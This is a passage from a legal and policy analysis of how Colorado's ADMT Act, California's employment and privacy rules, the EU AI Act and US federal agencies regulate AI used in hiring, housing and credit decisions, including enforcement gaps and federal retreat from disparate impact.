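California's AB 316 applies to any civil claim involving AI, but it only removes a defence. Other laws add duties based on the type of decision rather than the company's role. They list areas where a refusal does serious harm, such as work, housing and credit, and impose one set of duties on businesses that use automated technology to make decisions in those areas. A property manager whose agent screens both tenants and job applicants therefore owes both groups much the same notice.

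These duties add to sector law. To know whether they apply, a company has to work out how much the software contributed to the decision, instead of whether it is a creditor or an employment agency. Both questions are hard, and Colorado, California and the European Union set different thresholds for the software's contribution.

### Which decisions Colorado covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), usually called the ADMT Act after "automated decision-making technology", applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Sponsors introduced it on 1 May, the Senate gave final approval by 34 votes to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the legislature's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

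A consequential decision is one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven domains: education, employment, buying or renting a home in Colorado, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Worse prices or terms also count if they are likely to materially limit someone's access. Credit reporting isn't a domain, so compiling a file on someone matters only when the file is used for a decision in one of the seven.

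The Colorado Act excludes advertising, search, product recommendations, routine scheduling and the communication of decisions. An assistant that leaves some neighbourhoods out of a home search may therefore fall outside Colorado's Act, even though the company behind it may have violated the Fair Housing Act by steering the user.

Automated decision-making technology is technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. It is "covered" only if it materially influences a consequential decision, which means its output must be more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring people or narrowing the options.

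The legislature let the attorney general clarify this test, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions in August. The first would ignore the output only if its effect was trivial. The second would also ignore it if it was not a "substantial factor", which could be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role. If an employer gives interviews 80 percent of the weight and an AI score 20 percent, the score would count under the first version, because a fifth of the total is not trivial. Under the second, the employer would have a good argument that the score does not count.

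The department chose the substantial-factor version for its October draft. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). But Crenshaw objected to the draft's presumption that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw argued that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it also covers a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software.

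*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November and that they were not yet final in early December. As Staney describes the adopted text, the presumption now arises when the software ranks, scores or recommends someone and the deployer reviews the result before or during the decision. The employer can cite a decision against the software's advice as evidence to rebut the presumption. The presumption seems wider than before, since looking at the score is enough to trigger it.

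The rules give the example of a hiring manager who sees each candidate's AI score but also reviews work samples and interviews everyone. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. Evidence can include the time the manager had, their expertise and their authority to disagree. This division of the burden seems fair because the employer knows how it read the applications and the rejected candidate doesn't. If an agent sends rejections that nobody reviews, no presumption is needed because the agent's output is the decision.

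### What developers and deployers must do

A developer of covered technology must give each deployer a description of its intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell deployers about material updates. These duties apply only where someone marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology for consequential decisions. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

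Deployers must notify the people affected before using the technology, and a prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to tell the person in plain language what they decided and what role the technology played. They must also explain how to exercise the rights to correction and review, and how to get further information, including the system's name and developer and the sources of the personal data.

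Under the department's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a landlord who doubled a deposit because software scored the tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100 would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. A deployer that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach. A property manager relying on a language model would have the same trouble giving accurate reasons as a lender under Regulation B.

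Creditors can use one letter for both laws if the federal notice also contains what Colorado requires. But Colorado also requires notices for some decisions that federal law does not cover, such as the refusal of a short interest-free deposit loan. The August draft counted instalment plans as a financial service, so the applicant would get a Colorado notice if covered technology influenced the refusal.

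The right to correction fills a similar gap, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover files that a property manager compiles with its own software. In Colorado, an applicant who receives an adverse outcome can ask for instructions on obtaining the personal data and correcting factual errors. The right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can have a false eviction removed from the file but can't demand a higher score.

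The applicant can also request meaningful human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. According to Staney, the adopted rules require the deployer to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and prohibit using AI to assist with the review. This may be too slow to help a rental applicant, because the landlord will often have rented the apartment to someone else by then.

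### Cure periods and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company first gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. Companies that violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly aren't entitled to this, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

The Act makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and sets no separate penalty. The Consumer Protection Act generally allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a company failed to send 100 required notices and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2 million, but a company that sent the notices within the 60 days would usually pay nothing. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the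 work needs two-fifths of one employee.

### The exemption for conversational technology

The Act has a separate exemption for general-purpose assistants. It covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, refer them, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content, on two conditions. The technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit the use of its content in such a decision.

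The exemption fits a chatbot that tells a renter how deposits work or suggests three lenders, since the text expressly mentions referrals. It doesn't affect federal law, so a company that regularly refers users to lenders may still count as a creditor under Regulation B's discrimination rules.

The policy condition is stricter than the terms OpenAI and Anthropic have published. On a plain reading, neither company's policy prohibits using generated content in a consequential decision if a person reviews the output. A developer that wants the exemption would have to ban these uses outright, at least in Colorado, and give up customers who lawfully use its product for them.

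Under the marketing condition, if a developer suggests using its agent to find people who fit a job description, the attorney general could argue that the developer intends the agent to select workers. The developer could reply that finding profiles is search, which the Act excludes. That argument is stronger if the agent lists everyone who holds a forklift licence than if it lists the ten best candidates.

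The Act doesn't require a developer to enforce its policy, which is a weakness. A company could publish a ban, ignore it and keep the exemption, as long as its marketing and product settings didn't reveal this. But intention is one of the listed elements, and a court can infer it from conduct, much as the Federal Trade Commission judged Filiquarian by what it did despite its disclaimer.

### An agent that ranks tenants against its terms

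Suppose a developer's terms prohibit any use of its AI agent in housing decisions, and its marketing never mentions housing. A property manager in Denver subscribes anyway, uploads 200 rental applications and asks the agent to rank them. The manager accepts the top 50.

The manager can't rely on the exemption because the agent is communicating with a business, not with the applicants. The manager has also configured it for a consequential decision, and the marketing condition refers to configuration by "a person", not by the developer. Reading "a person" to mean only the developer would let the manager escape its duties by breaking the developer's terms, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted. The manager is a deployer and owes the 150 rejected applicants a notice and, on request, a review.

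The developer, by contrast, hardly needs the exemption. Even if this manager's use has made the agent covered technology, the developer must provide documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for, and its liability for discrimination is similarly limited. Learning that the manager ignores the terms doesn't seem to change this, because the Act's provision on awareness concerns uses consistent with the intended ones.

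So the manager must explain a decision made with software that the developer has no duty to explain to it. The Act requires the manager to pass on details about the system only to the extent that the developer provides them, but the duty to describe the agent's role has no such limit. A manager that can't explain the ranking has little choice but to review the applications itself.

If a software firm builds a tenant-ranking product on the same model and sells it to landlords, the firm is a developer and owes them documentation. The August draft would also have required the firm to obtain, as far as possible, any documentation that the model's developer had to produce, and to pass it on. A manager that builds the same tool only for its own use isn't a developer, because the Act excludes internal use.

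### Dividing fault and voiding indemnities

The Act leaves discrimination claims to existing state law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, but adds rules on liability. Where covered technology materially influenced the decision, a court must allocate relative fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for.

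If a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000 and finds the landlord 70 percent at fault and a screening company 30 percent, the landlord owes $70,000 and the company $30,000. If the landlord is bankrupt, the tenant collects only $30,000, unless existing law makes each defendant liable for the whole amount. The ADMT Act neither creates nor removes this joint and several liability.

It is less clear whether the Act lets a tenant or job applicant sue a developer who wasn't liable before. The Act provides that a developer "may be held liable" under state anti-discrimination law. A plaintiff could read this as settling, for Colorado, the question that *Mobley v. Workday* raises under federal law. But the Act also states that it creates no new private right of action. The cautious reading is that it divides liability that another statute already imposes.

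A contract clause is void if it makes a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts in using this technology. For example, a screening company whose contract makes landlords reimburse it for any discrimination claim couldn't enforce that clause where the company itself was at fault. A developer can still enforce such a clause if it met its documentation duties and never intended the use, so the developer in the Denver example could make the manager pay. Insurance remains lawful, and so do indemnities for other kinds of loss, such as a data breach.

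A cap on the developer's liability is harder to classify. It doesn't require the landlord to reimburse anyone, but the Act also covers terms that have the effect of an indemnity, and a very low cap might leave the landlord paying for the developer's mistakes.

### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's legislature passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and replaced it before that date. The 2024 Act was broader than its replacement and would have applied earlier in the process. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, with a parallel duty for developers. The new Act omits the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces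 Landmark AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

The newer wording also raises the threshold by requiring that a system affect the outcome of a decision. Under the 2024 Act, a system had only to assist a decision and be capable of altering it, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A duty of care against discrimination is hard to follow when nobody has agreed how much testing is enough, and a landlord with thirty apartments can't usefully assess the impact of a model it didn't build. Discrimination was already illegal without that duty. The new duties are also easier to check, since a company either sent the notice or didn't. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as shifting the focus from the technology to its effects on people,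 which is broadly what Wang and colleagues recommend for general-purpose AI.

The case against the new Act is that its notices come after the harm and show each person only their own refusal. Detecting disparate impact requires comparing groups, and the new Act doesn't require developers or deployers to do that. The 2024 Act would have given both a reason to test before anyone complained. Losing that incentive matters more because the federal government removed disparate impact from Regulation B in the same year. In its August notice, the department asked whether developers should at least have to disclose that they had done no testing. At the October hearing, consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pressed for stronger rules.

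The new Act will probably help people with mistakes in their files more than the old one would have, but do less to uncover bias. A tenant wrongly listed as evicted can now find out and object, but a company whose model favors people with certain surnames can send accurate notices for years without measuring the difference in outcomes.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado in April 2026 over the 2024 Act, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined on its side. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result, although the new Act has replaced the one xAI attacked. Staney writes that the court's order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

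The replacement removed much of what xAI objected to, including the duty to guard against discrimination. What remains is mostly factual notices to customers, which courts have generally been more willing to accept. Business groups still wanted more time, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the rules become final. The attorney general instead offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise doesn't bind him or his successor.

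A pause in enforcement by the attorney general does not stop private suits under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, because the attorney general never had the exclusive right to sue under it. The rules on relative fault and void indemnities apply in those suits, so they could matter before any notice duty does.

### California's two sets of rules

California regulates automated decisions through its employment discrimination law and its privacy law, and the two have very different thresholds.

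The California Civil Rights Council's employment rules took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a human make one, so a ranked list counts even if the recruiter reads every application. They apply to employers with at least five employees, fewer than Title VII requires. An employer must keep the system's data for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well, and what it did with the results.

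These rules also define an employer's agent as anyone who acts on its behalf in a function the employer traditionally performs, such as screening applicants, including through an automated system. This writes Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley* into state regulation. A supplier of hiring software is therefore easier to sue in California than under federal law, where the theory still depends on the courts. An applicant suing the developer of a general-purpose model that an employer merely prompts still has to show that the developer acted on the employer's behalf.

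The privacy rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act cover lending, housing, education and health care as well as employment. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's Act takes effect. They must tell people before using it, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. A business can usually refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse one for hiring tools that work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

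But the privacy rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. A person is involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, cited this test when it asked Colorado to raise its own threshold.

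California's privacy rules won't apply to many companies. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only to businesses covered by the underlying privacy law. These are mainly companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or with personal data on at least 100,000 people or households. If an AI agent rejects rental applications that no person has read, a small landlord in Fresno doesn't owe the applicants a privacy notice, but a landlord of the same size in Denver would owe them notices under Colorado's ADMT Act.

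### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates uses, but it regulates the product more heavily than Colorado does. Its main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruiting or selecting workers, including filtering applications, and judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

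The AI Act's list doesn't include choosing private tenants. A tool that scores whether a tenant can pay may still qualify, because it assesses creditworthiness, and the Act's preamble mentions housing among the things that credit scores affect. A tool that ranks tenants by their references probably doesn't qualify. American federal law therefore goes further beyond the AI Act in housing than in the other three fields, although other European laws prohibit discrimination by landlords.

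A system used for a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, a phrase Colorado's Act also uses. The exception never covers profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance or finances. Ranking job applicants is profiling, so a system that does it is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews each applicant.

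A recruiter who uses an AI score and then reads every application and interviews the finalists would thus get four different answers:

| Law | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Colorado's ADMT Act | Presumed to, unless the employer proves an independent review |
| California's employment rules | Yes, because the score helps a person decide |
| California's privacy rules | No, if the recruiter can interpret the score and overrule it |
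| EU AI Act | Yes, as a high-risk use |

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general-purpose agent is high-risk if its provider promotes it for sorting CVs. Its class is less clear if the provider merely doesn't rule out that use, though Nannini and colleagues doubt that a general disclaimer is enough to keep it out of the high-risk class.

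A system can also become high-risk when a deployer changes its intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, that deployer then becomes the provider, and the rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

Under the text of Article 25, an employer in Dublin becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it subscribes to a general-purpose agent whose terms exclude recruitment and sets the agent up to rank every job application. The employer must then manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, arrange logging and human oversight, assess the system's conformity with the Act, and register it, which are duties designed for a software manufacturer. Whether a single prompt would also change the system's purpose is open to argument, but a standing process for all applications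 looks much more like a change of purpose.

The original provider normally has to help the new one by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer in Dublin would therefore have the most duties and the least information, like the manager in Denver. But Colorado law requires notices and reviews from the manager, while EU law requires a manufacturer's paperwork from the employer. In Europe, it is more practical for an employer to buy a product sold for recruitment, because the product's provider has to do that paperwork.

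An employer that uses such a product as intended remains a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI. Anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Fines for breaching provider or deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

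The EU AI Act applies to American companies if they use an agent's output in the EU. A Denver property manager that uses an agent to reject Denver tenants has no duties under the Act, but a Denver company that uses one to shortlist people for its Dublin office does.

### The later European dates

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. The delay does not affect the documentation and copyright duties that developers of general-purpose models have had since August 2025, or the rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which still applies from August 2026.

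Until December 2027, the strongest European rule on these decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

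The EU's highest court interpreted this article broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a woman would repay, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, much as CoreLogic argued that its landlord customer did. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company whose agent scores European loan applicants can therefore legally be the decision-maker even though somebody else sends the refusal.

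## Which regulator has authority, and where none does

The data protection authority that oversees SCHUFA can audit the company whether its scores go to banks or to landlords. No American agency has similar authority across lending, housing, employment and credit reporting. Each enforces particular statutes against particular companies, so four or five agencies can have authority over what an agent does in one afternoon, and parts of that work can fall outside the authority of any of them.

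### Who can inspect and who can only sue

Agencies also differ in how they find violations. Some can examine a company, which means sending staff to read its files and test its systems even when they don't suspect a violation. Others investigate, usually after a complaint, and then sue. This matters for AI agents because people left off a shortlist seldom know that software sorted them, so they have no reason to complain.

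| Enforcer | Whom it can reach | Can it inspect without a complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Lenders, loan brokers, consumer reporting agencies and their service providers | Yes, for banks with over $10 billion in assets, mortgage companies, payday lenders and larger companies in some other markets, including credit reporting |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Most businesses other than banks | No, but it can demand documents and sue |
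| Bank supervisors | Banks, credit unions and some of the banks' suppliers | Yes |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Anyone the Fair Housing Act covers | Not private landlords in general; it investigates complaints, including its own |
| Justice Department | Landlords and lenders with a pattern of discrimination; state and local government employers | No, it sues |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Employers, employment agencies and unions | It can open age and equal-pay investigations itself; otherwise it needs a formal charge |
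| State attorneys general | Businesses that deal with people in their state | Usually not, but state licensing departments can inspect lenders and brokers |
| Private plaintiffs | Whoever the statute lets them sue | No, they get the other side's evidence only after suing |

The CFPB can examine mortgage brokers of any size, so a developer whose assistant became one would have to show examiners how it picks lenders. The bureau wouldn't routinely examine the property manager's deposit lender, because it makes neither mortgages nor payday loans. A state licensing department may be the only body that does. In April 2025 the bureau's managers also told staff to halve the number of examinations and concentrate on the largest banks.

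Four agencies supervise banks and credit unions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the state banks between them, and the National Credit Union Administration covers credit unions. Under a 1962 statute, the three bank supervisors can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank, as if the bank had done the work itself. Congress let the credit union agency's equivalent power lapse at the end of 2001. If a bank and a credit union buy loan screening from the same AI supplier, the bank's supervisor can examine the supplier, but the credit union's can't.

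The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing, which is the closest it comes to an inspection. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions.

HUD and the EEOC mostly act on complaints. If HUD brings a charge after a complaint, either side can move the case to federal court, where the Justice Department takes it over. A job applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state, before suing under Title VII. The EEOC itself rarely sues. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits over substantive issues nationwide in the year to 30 September 2026, across every kind of workplace discrimination, plus at least a dozen to enforce subpoenas.

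### How the gaps arise

Even when each of an agent's actions has an enforcer, the enforcers may each miss a pattern across them. Suppose a property manager's agent accepts 12 of 40 rental applicants with foreign surnames and 20 of 40 others, then shortlists job applicants in the same numbers. HUD could ask for the rental records and the EEOC for the hiring records. Courts often look for a gap of at least two standard deviations before they rule out chance, and each of these gaps is about 1.8. The combined gap, 24 of 80 against 40 of 80, is about 2.6, but neither agency has a reason to calculate it. The combined records wouldn't prove a violation of housing or employment law, but they would be good evidence that the agent treats surnames differently whatever the task.

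The developer whose model caused such a gap may have no examiner. Landlords and employers have no routine supervisors, so nobody examines their suppliers either. In finance, the CFPB can examine the service providers of the companies it supervises, but a developer that sells the same model to businesses in general probably isn't one. Bank supervisors have a better claim to authority if the developer sells directly to a bank, though their claim is less certain if the bank buys from a software firm that builds on the developer's model.

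A regulator can sometimes get evidence from a supplier it has no authority to examine. Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied for a job at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia and did badly on a personality test from a company called Kronos. After she filed a charge, the EEOC subpoenaed Kronos, which had never been her prospective employer. In 2010 the Third Circuit let the commission seek evidence covering more than one state and one kind of job. It did not let the commission get documents about the test's effect on Black applicants, because Sandy had complained only about disability.

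The EEOC could probably use the same power against the supplier of a hiring agent. But someone would first have to file a charge, and the charge would limit which records the commission could see. Some of those records may already be gone, because developers commonly delete business customers' prompts within about a month, while applicants have at least 180 days to file.

Some acts don't meet any of the statutory definitions. Suppose the owner of a nine-person shop in Texas asks a free AI assistant about a job applicant, and the model invents a theft conviction. The shop is too small for Title VII. The developer can argue that it charged no fee and never meant to supply consumer reports, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't apply either. The applicant could sue for defamation if she found out about the false claim.

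The FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, would help the applicant only a little. The FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy in July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC doesn't regard invented facts that result from the technology's limits as violations in themselves, though it may object if a company misrepresents how often they occur. The FTC could act against a developer that exaggerated its model's accuracy, but that wouldn't get the applicant the job.

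In other cases a duty exists, but the person it protects can't enforce it. Since a 2003 amendment, most courts have held that only public agencies can enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act's requirement to notify people of an adverse action. A tenant therefore usually can't sue a landlord who never sends the notice. Without it, the tenant doesn't learn which company supplied the report and so can't ask that company to correct it. Individuals also can't sue under the FTC Act or the Consumer Financial Protection Act, and Colorado's new notice duties depend on a public official for enforcement.

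When a successful lawsuit would recover little money, the effect can be the same as having no right to sue. A person who wins a disparate impact case under Title VII can recover back pay and legal fees, but not damages for distress or punitive damages, so few lawyers would take the case for one applicant who lost one interview.

### The federal withdrawal since 2025

These gaps widened when federal agencies stopped using some of their powers. On 27 January 2025, the EEOC removed from its website its AI hiring guidance, which explained that Title VII's rules on adverse impact apply to software that selects workers. The removal did not change employers' legal duties, because Congress gave the EEOC no power to write substantive rules under Title VII and the guidance had never bound a court.

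President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It also gave disparate impact cases low priority and directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. In July 2025 the OCC instructed its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in bank lending. The CFPB later rewrote Regulation B, and HUD proposed to delete its own disparate impact rule.

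On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Chang points out that the change does not affect disparate impact claims against private employers, because Congress wrote those into Title VII.

The Justice Department turned to Title VII on 9 June 2026 with an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It interprets disparate impact as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. This interpretation also makes the employer's defence much easier. Under the opinion, an employer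 need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, while the person suing must prove that the practice directly caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one.

The constitutional worry is serious. Justice Scalia wrote in 2009 that the conflict between disparate impact and equal protection would have to be settled "sooner or later", and the Supreme Court still hasn't settled it. The opinion's easier defence is harder to reconcile with the statute, because Congress amended Title VII in 1991 partly to restore the business necessity test that the Court had loosened in 1989. An employer whose agent marks down applicants for gaps in their work history could probably satisfy the Justice Department by showing that the criterion is useful, but a judge would still have to ask whether it was job-related and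 a business necessity.

Lawyers disagree about which agencies the DOJ opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green thinks it binds only the EEOC. The opinion doesn't bind judges, and private claims remain available, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers.

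The FTC followed on 7 August with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, in which it gave up disparate impact claims of every kind and all discrimination claims under Section 5. It will still sue lenders for intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to its announcement. Those suits would not cover most of the ways an agent could discriminate without being told to.

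Regulators also stand to lose evidence. The EEOC voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. The report can show an investigator which employers to look at, though it wouldn't prove that a hiring agent is biased. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to object before comments closed on 24 August. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records in the autumn.

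Courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so people usually can't sue to make an agency bring these cases. The next president could reverse the policy just as quickly. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the FTC has only two members, both Republican, and that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may remove commissioners over policy differences.

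### What the end of *Chevron* deference changes

None of these agencies can repeal a statute, so disparate impact claims remain available under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. But courts, not agencies, now decide what an unclear statute means. From 1984, under *Chevron v. NRDC*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. *Loper Bright* ended that requirement in June 2024.

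*Loper Bright* makes it harder for any agency to stretch an old statute to cover AI. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the FTC relied on the decision when it gave up disparate impact in credit cases. But the decision also weakens the withdrawal from disparate impact, because the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII gets no automatic deference either. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it persuades them, and Chang lists consistency with the agency's earlier positions as one factor they consider. That factor counts against an agency that has just abandoned a position it had held since the 1970s.

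The CFPB has firmer authority than the other regulators because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act expressly tells it to write regulations, and *Loper Bright* leaves room for powers that Congress has delegated. The Act also protects lenders who follow a bureau regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. Suppose a lender's model rejects a disproportionate share of Hispanic applicants in 2027, and in 2029 a court holds that the Act does allow disparate impact claims. The applicants could still sue within the five-year limit, but the lender could argue that it owes them nothing because it followed the bureau's 2026 rule.

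### Federal attempts to override state law

As federal agencies pull back, state law matters more, but the administration has been trying to limit it too. No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts to limit them up to the end of November: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement.

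Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The framework, published on 20 March 2026, called for Congress to set a light national standard.

In its July proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC argued that a state law might require a developer to distort a model's output without telling users. This would deceive them under Section 5, and the federal statute would then override the state law by implication. The proposal uses Colorado as its example. State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission to drop the statement, arguing that it falsely assumes AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable.

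The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group that usually favours less regulation, also objected. It told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. That seems right for Colorado's replacement statute, which mostly requires notices, corrections and human review. A landlord can send a tenant an accurate notice without distorting anything. The theory would be stronger against a state law that required developers to change what their models say and keep the change secret.

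Congress could override state law much more securely. In June two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable law, as well as rules for deployers and users.

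A Denver landlord's duty to notify rejected tenants would therefore survive the FRONTIER Act. The developer's duty to document known harmful uses is less certain to survive, because it closely resembles risk transparency. The Act would displace more of Colorado's law if it defined "developer" to include every firm that builds a tenant-ranking product on someone else's model, rather than only the companies that train the largest models.

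The House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. The bill will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of the House, unless Congress passes it first. On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed.

### Courts and states as a substitute

Some people think the gaps matter less than a list of them makes it seem. Private plaintiffs, not federal agencies, brought the cases against Workday, SafeRent, CoreLogic and Eightfold. Courts had no trouble applying statutes from the 1960s and 1970s to software, and SafeRent changed its product without any new AI law. Some gaps are also deliberate. Congress exempted small employers and owner-occupied buildings because it didn't want federal law to govern them, and using an AI agent doesn't obviously change that judgement.

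States can act without federal regulators. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its AI underwriting. The state alleged that the model counted the default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that a separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Massachusetts brought this disparate impact case to settlement the same summer that federal agencies were abandoning the theory.

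Private lawsuits and state attorneys general do enforce the law, but both have limits. Mobley sued in 2023 and is still waiting for a ruling on whether the software discriminated. The tenant in the SafeRent case knew which score had counted against her, but someone whose details an agent never passed on has nothing to put in a complaint. A borrower in a state without an active attorney general gets little help from enforcement in Massachusetts.

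General consumer protection law could in principle reach acts that no sector statute covers. In 2020 Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, proposed using Section 5 as a "gap-filler" against discrimination across the economy, and the commission brought several claims on that theory from 2022. The present commission argues that Congress would not have written Section 5 to fill gaps in civil rights statutes passed decades later. Section 5 also names no protected groups. Both are strong arguments about the text, and no court has accepted the broader theory. Without that theory, federal discrimination law covers only what the sector statutes cover.

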